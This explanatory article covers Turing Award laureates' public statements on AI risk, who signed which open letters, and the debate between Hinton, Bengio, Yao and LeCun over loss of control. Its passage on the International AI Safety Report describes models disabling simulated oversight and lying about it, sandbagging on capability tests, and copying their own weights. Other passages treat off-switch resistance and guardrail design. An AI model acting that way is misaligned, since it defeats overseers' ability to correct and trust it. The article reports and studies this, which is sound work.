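# What Turing Award winners have said about AI risk, and which statements they signed

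## The main statements on AI risk and the laureates who signed them

The ACM A. M. Turing Award is the highest prize in computer science. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has given it every year since 1966, to 81 people in total. The latest laureates are Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard, who won the 2025 award for their work on quantum information, according to NSF's *Pioneers of quantum information science recognized with 2025 ACM A.M. Turing Award*. Most laureates are known for work outside artificial intelligence, in fields such as programming languages, databases and cryptography. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are among the exceptions, having shared the 2018 award for their work on deep neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. They disagree about how dangerous those systems could become.

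Some AI harms already exist, including biased or false output, misinformation and the concentration of economic power in a few companies. Others would come from people who deliberately use AI to do damage, for example to design weapons. The sharpest dispute is about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Some laureates think this could lead to human extinction or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Risks of this size are called existential risks.

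Since March 2023, several organisations have published short statements on AI risk and collected signatures for them. The statements ask for very different things, and a person can agree with one but not another. In May 2023, for example, Hinton agreed that the risk of extinction deserves attention but thought it useless to call for a halt to AI development.

### What a signer agrees to

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest large language model (an AI system that first learns to predict text). FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the request did not cover other AI research or existing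 products. It suggests measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. It also concedes that the coordination FLI hoped for would take longer than six months. Signers did not have to believe that human-level AI was near. For people who doubted that it was, the FAQ points to the misuse of existing systems, such as a drug-discovery model that researchers had turned to generating biochemical weapons.

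The *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023, commits its signers to much less. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or policy, and doesn't specify how extinction would happen. In the preamble, the organisers explained that they kept it short because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because a brief text would show how many experts share that concern.

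The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement drew a wider coalition than the FLI letter by dropping the call for a pause. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 22-word statement after criticising the FLI letter for lacking technical detail about where to pause. The headline of CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the statement does not compare the size of the two risks.

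Bengio and Andrew Yao, a theorist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who won the 2000 award, helped to start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a separate series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, in October 2023. According to the organisers, the first statement, from a meeting near Oxford, called for coordinated research and governance. The Beijing statement of March 2024 recommended red lines to prevent catastrophic and existential risks. The Venice statement that September described AI safety as a global public good, and the Shanghai statement of July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. These statements are longer and more specific than the CAIS sentence, so signing one shows more about what the signer wants governments to do.

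The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, goes further than the institute's earlier statements. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the prohibition has conditions for ending rather than a minimum length, but the statement names no body to judge whether those conditions have been met.

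Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His remark appears in FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which FLI's site now dates to March 2026. Until someone can meet the conditions, though, the effect is the same as a ban. The preamble lists several concerns, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to possible extinction, and a signer may have any of them in mind.

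The MisAnthropic Statement of 18 November 2026 concerns a single company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. CAIS organised the statement and released it the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* objects that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that does the work of building better AI) while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The statement attributes the warning that such AI could escape human control to Anthropic, so someone who finds the warning groundless can sign without contradiction. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers include AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, so some signers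 probably do find the warning groundless.

### Who signed what

The table covers ten laureates. "Declined" means the person publicly refused to sign and gave a reason. A dash means only that there is no confirmed signature. The person may never have seen the statement, or may have signed it but be far down a long list. The superintelligence statement had almost 65,000 signatures within its first weeks.

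| Laureate (award year) | FLI pause letter, March 2023 | CAIS statement, May 2023 | IDAIS statements, 2023 to 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio (2018) | Signed | Signed | Signed in 2023 and twice in 2024 | Signed | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2018) | Declined | Signed | Signed twice in 2024; attended in 2025 | Signed | – |
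| Andrew Yao (2000) | – | – | Signed in 2023 and twice in 2024; attended in 2025 | Signed | – |
| Joseph Sifakis (2007) | On a copied list | Signed | – | – | – |
| Andrew Barto (2024) | On a copied list, before the award | Signed, before the award | – | – | – |
| Martin Hellman (2015) | – | Signed | – | – | – |
| Judea Pearl (2011) | – | – | – | – | Signed |
| Yann LeCun (2018) | Declined | – | – | – | – |
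| Edward Feigenbaum (1994) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Richard Sutton (2024) | – | – | – | – | – |

Seven of the 81 laureates have signed at least one of these texts. That is a small share, although many of the 81 died before 2023. Bengio has signed the most, four of the five.

The CAIS column is based on the organiser's own list. A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has far more names but the same five laureates. The five do not include Feigenbaum, a pioneer of AI programs built on expert knowledge, or Sutton, who shared the 2024 award with Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that LeCun had not signed at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety said in its press release that no leaders from Meta, his employer at the time, had signed.

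The count of laureates in that press release is now out of date. On 30 May 2023 CAIS announced three Turing Award winners: Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. Its list now has five. Barto had signed by the day of the launch but had not yet won the award, so CAIS introduced him as an author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Joseph Sifakis, a specialist in checking that hardware and software behave as intended, had held the award since 2007, and the list gives it beside his name. Either he signed after the launch or CAIS overlooked him when it counted. CAIS lists Hellman and Sifakis, whose awards were not for AI research, under "Other Notable Figures" and the other three under "AI Scientists".

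The evidence for who signed the pause letter is weaker. Mila, Bengio's institute, confirmed his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The evidence for Sifakis and Barto is *List of Signatories in the Letter*, a blogger's copy that lists them 63rd and 94th. The copy may contain false entries, because the letter leaked before its planned release and, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) admitted, someone maliciously added people who had not signed. FLI later vouched for the names at the top of its list. Both men are fairly near the top of the copy and also signed the CAIS statement, so their entries are probably genuine.

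The organisers of the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists label each participant with the statements they signed. Yao and Bengio are labelled as signatories for the first three meetings, and Hinton for Beijing and Venice. Fortune (2024) likewise named all three among the experts behind the Venice appeal. Hinton and Yao also attended the 2025 Shanghai meeting, which ended in a consensus statement, but the organisers label only Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, as having signed it. It seems more likely that the web page is unfinished than that everyone else refused to sign, but the table records only attendance for Shanghai.

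The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Bengio, Hinton and Yao as signers of the superintelligence statement. Pearl was the only laureate among the first people named on the MisAnthropic site.

The table omits broader appeals. In January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts called for research into keeping AI safe and controllable, but set no limit on its development. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute dates to 24 March 2026, calls for AI that amplifies human abilities instead of replacing people. Someone could support either text without expecting humans to lose control of AI.

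### Why Hinton and LeCun did not sign the pause letter

Hinton was still working at Google when the pause letter appeared. He left soon afterwards, and Fortune reported that he had held back from criticising any company while Google employed him. But he told CNN that he had not signed because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't." He did not think anyone could stop the progress.

He told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", as Fortune (2023) reported. In the same interview he said he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk", and that the risk was close enough that people should be working hard on it now. He wanted development to continue because the possible benefits were so large, but with comparable resources going into safety.

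FLI's staff responded to the worry about China by arguing that six months is too short for a rival to catch up, and that nobody wins by being first to build a powerful system that may be uncontrollable. This addresses the fear that American companies would lose their lead, but it does less to answer Hinton's objection that the work would continue somewhere whatever American laboratories did.

LeCun rejected the letter. "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise," he wrote on Twitter, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*. He later deleted the tweet but did not change his view. He explained it in April 2023 in a public conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which is transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

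LeCun's first complaint was that a delay in research would amount to "a new wave of obscurantism". He said governments should regulate the products that reach the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but leave research alone, since research is also how people learn to make technology safer. He compared AI to the printing press. The Catholic Church feared that printing would destroy society, and in a sense it did, leading to religious wars among other things, but it also spread science and democracy. The Ottoman Empire blocked printing and, in his telling, became an intellectual backwater. He also thought the discussion was premature, like designing seatbelts for a car that does not exist, because nobody yet had a design for a system with human-level intelligence.

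Ng also objected that competing laboratories and countries would not slow down on request, and that a law forcing them to would be terrible innovation policy. He thought it would be better to ask for more money for safety research, or for more transparency and auditing.

When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun said a developer should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm, but he would not stop AI research.

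LeCun and FLI disagree less than it seems about what to restrict. LeCun said in the same conversation that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was no longer research but product development, and he was willing to regulate products. FLI had asked to halt only the largest training runs. Their main disagreement is about when to act. LeCun would wait for harm to appear on a small scale and then correct it, as engineers did with early cars that had poor brakes and no seatbelts. That works when the first serious failure is small and reversible, and people who fear loss of control doubt that it would be.

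### Signatures and beliefs

When asked about his split with Bengio, an old friend, LeCun attributed Bengio's signature to politics. He said Bengio distrusts companies that control a technology for profit and objects to secrecy in AI research. In a separate exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which appears in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, LeCun said he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability".

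Aaronson replied that Bengio had published a statement to go with his signature, saying nobody could be certain that such tools would never be used in ways catastrophic to society. Aaronson added that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. The CAIS statement, with both men's names at the top, partly supports Aaronson, because it shows that they take extinction seriously enough to want a global effort against it. But it gives no probability, so it can't settle LeCun's claim, which was about whether they think extinction is likely.

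Missing signatures are just as easy to misread. Yao is not on the CAIS list, whose signers agreed only that extinction should be treated as a priority, yet two years later he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Anyone who used the CAIS list to count worried laureates would have missed him. Hinton declined to support a six-month pause in 2023 but signed a prohibition with no end date in 2025. The pause applied to anything stronger than GPT-4, whereas the prohibition applies to machines that outdo every human. Hinton's 2025 signature does not show whether he now expects China to stop.

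A signature is also better evidence of a signer's views if the signer had a say in the text. FLI staff drafted the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK," the staff wrote. Bengio's signature is therefore better evidence of his views than Sifakis's or Barto's is of theirs. Pearl's signature on the MisAnthropic Statement is even harder to interpret, because the other signers include both Max Tegmark, who leads FLI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the best-known accelerationist movement. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said the signers "disagree on almost everything".

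## Why Hinton, Bengio and Yao fear losing control of AI

Hinton, Bengio and Yao have signed different statements, but they share an argument about how people could lose control of AI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper published in Science in May 2024, lists them as the first three of its 25 authors. They and their co-authors warned that unchecked development could lead to deaths on a large scale and even human extinction. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to be ready to halt the development of systems that showed worrying abilities.

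### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the premise that AI will be better than people at most of what gives people control over the world, such as science, programming, planning and persuasion. Hinton stresses this more than the other two because he thinks digital systems have a better way of learning than brains.

The next premise is that a system with a goal will also pursue sub-goals that help it achieve that goal. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it, and Hinton said of today's systems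 that "their main concern is not our well-being". He also thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control simply because that is how to get things done.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio offers a set of hypotheses about where such sub-goals come from. Developers first train a model to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals, and much of that text is about survival and control. They then use reinforcement learning to make rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, the model keeps acting as if it were still being rewarded. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it are useful for almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding ways to succeed may discover these strategies without being asked to. Bengio adds that his explanation doesn't require AI to be conscious.

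None of this would matter much if developers could guarantee that an AI system's aims matched theirs, but a central premise for Bengio is that nobody yet knows how. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two ways in which training goes wrong. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

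The last premise is that competition discourages caution. Companies and countries that take time over safety risk falling behind those that don't. Bengio often makes this point about the leading laboratories, and much of Yao's work with Western scientists has been an attempt to address the same problem between countries.

The premise about sub-goals is the weakest, at least in the form the conclusion needs. An AI system that cheats on a test has pursued a sub-goal, but to take control from people it would have to stick to its aims for a long time, in many different situations and against efforts to correct it. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the research and found too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would develop into such persistent aims. The premise about ability looks much less speculative now than it did in 2023.

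### Hinton's change of mind

On 1 May 2023, Hinton, then 75, told the New York Times that he had resigned from Google after ten years there. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

In his last years at Google, Hinton looked for ways to run neural networks on low-power analogue hardware, which works more like a brain. This made him notice how much would be lost by giving up digital hardware. A neural network stores what it learns as numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between its units. A developer can run thousands of identical copies of a digital model, let each study different data, and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy has what all of them learned.

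People can't do this, because each brain is wired differently and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's. They have to put what they know into words. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits of information, whereas copies of a large model can exchange billions of numbers at once. He was also struck that GPT-4 had far more factual knowledge than any person, though he believed it had only about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He thought it might have a better learning algorithm.

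Hinton accepts that brains still learn from far fewer examples than AI and use much less energy. His comparison of the two is a good reason to expect AI to pass people in knowledge, and it explains why his timelines changed so abruptly, but it has no bearing on the goals such a system would have.

### Hinton's estimates

Before 2023 Hinton thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or longer. In May 2023 he changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He gave the same range in August 2025.

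Hinton's best-known estimate dates from December 2024, when he told the BBC that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. Earlier that year he had said that his own estimate was above 50 percent before he allowed for the opinions of other experts. The lower figure therefore partly reflects the views of colleagues who are less worried.

By then, Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks in the 1980s. The prize made politicians and journalists more willing to listen to Hinton, though it is not evidence for his forecasts. In his short speech at the banquet, he listed existing dangers, such as mass surveillance and fraud, and then turned to digital beings more intelligent than people. He said nobody knew whether humans could stay in control of them, and that companies chasing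 short-term profits would not put safety first.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10 to 20 percent figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton has made bad predictions. In 2016, for example, he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He replied to Huang that people had also said rogue AI agents talking to each other were science fiction, "and it's all happened", as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

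Hinton also said that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts the number but isn't worried by it. Huang, however, was questioning where the number came from, and Hinton has no model or track record to derive it from. His argument would still hold if the true figure were 2 percent, but not if the risk were negligible, and neither man has shown whether it is. Staying off the bus also has a downside in this case, because Hinton himself expects great benefits from AI, especially in medicine.

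### Maternal instincts, and Hinton's position in 2026

Hinton used to propose little beyond more safety research, but at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. He thought attempts to keep a superintelligence submissive would fail because it would find ways around them. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, who has strong instincts to respond when it cries. He also thought an AI that cared about people in this way would not want to lose the instinct, even if it could rewrite itself.

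The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and a baby has little agency. Hinton also admitted that he did not know how engineers would reproduce the maternal care that evolution produced. His proposal changes the goal that developers would try to give AI, but it doesn't include a method for reliably giving AI any goal.

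His position became more urgent in 2026. On 16 September he briefed US senators behind closed doors, then told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. According to Ma, he wants independent evaluators to test models, much as the US drug regulator checks that medicines are safe. He compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. In October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record each containment failure.

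By November Hinton seemed to want to slow AI development too, and Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, placed him firmly among those who do. He told her there was "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity, though people could still do many things to prevent it. He was glad that Anthropic warns of the dangers, but was not convinced that it should keep developing AI in case China gets there first. In 2023 he had cited China as a reason a pause would not work. He may still doubt that everyone will stop, but he no longer seems to think that is a good enough reason to continue.

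### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio, who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, used to think catastrophic risk was a distant problem that other people would solve in time. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," he wrote in a 2026 open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, so he believed what he needed to in order to continue it.

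After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio concluded that the field was much closer to highly capable AI than he had assumed and still had no method for controlling it. He has also said that he couldn't bear to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance. When he signed the pause letter in March 2023, he warned that "six months is not going to be enough", according to Mila. That July he told the US Senate that human-level AI, which researchers had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

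Bengio's account of his own bias is candid and may well apply to other researchers. It doesn't show that his present view is right, since people can also have motives for alarm. The case for his view has to come from evidence about AI systems, and since 2023 he has led the main international effort to collect it.

### What the International AI Safety Report found

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Bengio chairs it, and Hinton and Yao are among its senior advisers. The second edition, from February 2026, has more than 100 contributors and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent Bengio's own views.

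Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They concluded that current systems lacked the abilities for this. Agents lost track of long tasks, failed when something unexpected happened and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. But the length of the tasks agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

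Most of the worrying behaviour appeared in laboratory tests. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after reading that a high score would restrict their use. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. But an instruction to succeed at all costs strongly encourages such behaviour, so experiments that used it are better evidence that models can behave this way than that they tend to.

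The evidence stops before December 2025, and some of it is now out of date. After a year of incidents with AI agents, including the one at OpenAI in July, Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He wanted safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. He was using the phrase more loosely than the report he chairs does. OpenAI could still pause its training after the incidents, so people had not permanently lost control. The incidents show that agents will evade human limits even outside experiments designed to provoke such behavior.

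### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project, Scientist AI, is an attempt to get the benefits of intelligence without building a system that has goals. He reasons that if sub-goals come from training systems to achieve things in the world, developers should train a system only to understand and predict.

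Scientist AI would have two parts. The first, an internal model of how the world works, would generate theories that could explain the available data. The second would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would not prefer any particular outcome, and it would get no reward for changing what people do.

Developers could then use it as a guardrail around an ordinary AI agent:

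1. The agent proposes an action, such as running a piece of code.
2. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm.
3. If the probability is above a threshold that people have set, the guardrail blocks the action. Otherwise the agent may go ahead.

The estimate takes account of every plausible theory and weights each by how well the data support it:

P(harm | action) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

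Suppose one theory has a probability of 90 percent and implies a 1 percent chance of harm, while a rival with a probability of 10 percent implies a 50 percent chance. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9 percent. With a threshold of 2 percent, the guardrail would block the action, but a system that used only the more probable theory would allow it. Bengio therefore wants an AI that remains unsure, because a confident mistake by a powerful system could be impossible to undo.

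No one has shown that this can be built at the level of the best agents. There are too many possible theories to sum exactly, so a real system would have to approximate and might miss the theory that matters. People would have to define harm, which can be slow or indirect, and set a threshold low enough to be safe without stopping useful work. The agent might also split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless. And a user could easily turn a good predictor into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action.

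Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for using an AI without goals of its own to judge and block other models. But a safety case is only as sound as its assumptions, and Bengio and colleagues list such AI only as a direction for research. Even a working guardrail would protect only against agents whose developers chose to use it.

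Bengio has nevertheless become more hopeful about the technical problem. In an October 2026 letter, he announced that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work and wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control. He is much less hopeful that there will be time to follow it. In the letter, he doubted that governments would regulate soon enough and urged safety-minded researchers to consider leaving the leading companies. On 24 November, CBS News ran an interview under the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

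### Yao and the dialogues between China and the West

Yao, who moved from Princeton to Tsinghua University in 2004, has worked on the race between countries, which a guardrail in Montreal does little to address. He has done so through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which he and Bengio convened with Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. At the first meeting, at Ditchley Park just before the governments' summit in 2023, the participants asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as the Science paper later did.

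In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists made a more specific proposal to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. They then presented it to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers of the dialogues.

A prohibition of this kind needs a way to tell when a system is about to break it. At the Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Gardels describes their full plan in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers of models above a threshold would have to submit a safety case, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. An international body would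 coordinate the national authorities and could eventually make access to markets conditional on meeting global standards. Separate funds would pay for research on verification, so that countries could check each other's claims.

At the Shanghai meeting on deception in July 2025, participants said some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They called for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, red lines that countries could verify, and systems that are safe by design rather than through safeguards added later. That last demand is close to Bengio's aim at LawZero.

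When the group met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, its main concern was attacks by people using AI. The participants expected criminal groups, terrorists and even individuals with few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of national governments within a year. In a statement that Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published in English and Chinese, they wrote that some damage was now likely. They asked governments to strengthen critical infrastructure and to agree with developers on legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. Under their proposal, developers would give trusted defenders early access so that the defenders could fix weaknesses first. Their most urgent demand for biology was mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

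Loss of control was still on the agenda, and the participants described the cyberattacks as a warning of what could follow, including loss of control over more autonomous systems. China and the United States probably also find it easier to agree on misuse, since neither gains when a criminal can shut down a power grid. But the dialogues cannot bind anyone. The demands have become more detailed since 2023, while the competition they are meant to restrain has continued.

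Bengio and Yao also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities with contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition covered how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after deployment. The July 2026 edition adds ways for society to withstand failures, because prevention had not been enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reported that AI behaviour which undermines control had become a major obstacle to safety testing in practice. Developers were also using AI to oversee other AI, so their staff might struggle to check whether the oversight worked.

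Yao speaks about existential risk less often than Hinton or Bengio, and he has drawn attention to things that AI cannot do. In a July 2026 talk, reported by Hu (2026) for the Chinese news site The Paper, he said that any AI on today's computers is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. However much data it has, it can't solve the halting problem, which is to find a single method that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. He also said that certain encryption systems, such as ElGamal, provably resist attack by any computer. He thinks knowing these limits is essential for keeping AI safe and controllable.

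These limits offer less protection than they may seem to. The security proof for ElGamal assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard. A system that found a fast solution would break the encryption, and an attacker who stole a key wouldn't need one. An AI system could also outwit people without solving the halting problem, which people can't solve either. Because the halting problem is unsolvable, no general method can examine every possible program and tell whether it will ever do something harmful, which also limits anyone trying to control AI.

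## Why LeCun rejects the extinction argument

In June 2023 LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He thinks that today's language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He also thinks engineers can build machines that pursue set objectives within guardrails, and can make them safer by correcting mistakes, as they did with aircraft. He worries more that a few companies might control AI.

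LeCun expects other designs to succeed where language models fail, so the limits of language models could only delay the danger. His case against extinction therefore depends mostly on his claims about motives and guardrails. He expects people to stay in charge of the machines, unlike Richard Sutton, who also rejects predictions of doom but thinks AI may rightly take our place.

### Language models and the physical world

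LeCun argues that the text language models learn from leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching and handling things. He also argues that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal model of how a system's surroundings change. A system with one could predict the results of an action before taking it. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he called language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026.

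In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that current AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. According to Park (2026), who reported the event for the South Korean news site iNews24, he also said that robots will need a completely new kind of system to do things they were not trained to do.

The mathematical exception soon became much larger, as AI systems found proofs that they could not have found by repeating what people already knew. On 26 October OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've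 been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

But LeCun can fairly reply that mathematics and programming are special because a computer can check a proof or run a program, which gives an AI system reliable feedback on a huge number of attempts. A robot learning by trial and error in a kitchen learns more slowly and breaks things. The proofs therefore refute the broad claim that language models only replay knowledge, but they don't show that these models understand the physical world.

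A system that could program better than any human could do great harm through computer networks, even if it didn't know how to pour a glass of water. LeCun also predicted in June 2023 that language models would soon be obsolete, according to a comment on a blog post about a debate he took part in, but more than three years later they are still the basis of most chatbots and many agents.

### The 2019 argument about the off switch

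LeCun's best-known statement on motives is *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a short article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate, "any more than horns do." In their account, animals evolved a survival instinct, which can lead to an impulse to dominate others. AI did not have to evolve, so it has no such instinct unless someone builds one in.

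LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell replied that a machine can resist being switched off without having an instinct to do so. The Next Web (2019) covered the debate, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it. Instrumental convergence is the technical name for the argument about sub-goals.

Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p. The robot's expected reward is then:

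- 1 − p if it leaves the person alone
- 1 if it disables the person first

If p is above zero, however small, the best plan is to press the button. Russell's robot feels no hatred and has no desire for power.

LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build a superintelligent machine without safeguards in its objective. In Russell's example, the designer could subtract a penalty, c, for disabling a person. Pressing the button would then be worth 1 − c, and the robot would leave the person alone whenever c was larger than p. LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but engineers fit brakes.

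The penalty works against the button, but the robot might have other ways to stay on. Zador, defending LeCun, suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he wanted to prevent that too. A penalty for hurting people would not rule out the force field, and a designer would have to think of every such plan in advance or find a more general rule.

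LeCun also argued that the robot would lose its reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee. He said it would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that people could build a second machine solely to stop it, which would win because specialised machines beat general ones. He thought sub-goals were much weaker drives than built-in objectives. But a robot with a goal that never ends, such as making as much money as possible, would keep its reason to survive. The second machine would have the same problem as the first, because someone has to specify its objective correctly.

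Bengio, who was trying to mediate, was much less worried then than he is now. He thought people would probably learn to give machines suitable objectives, but he could not be sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If failure meant extinction, a 0.1 percent risk would mean about eight million expected deaths. LeCun did not accept that the risk of accidentally building a machine that threatened human existence was high. He wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such."

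Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody created fossil-fuel companies in order to endanger humanity.

### Objectives and guardrails

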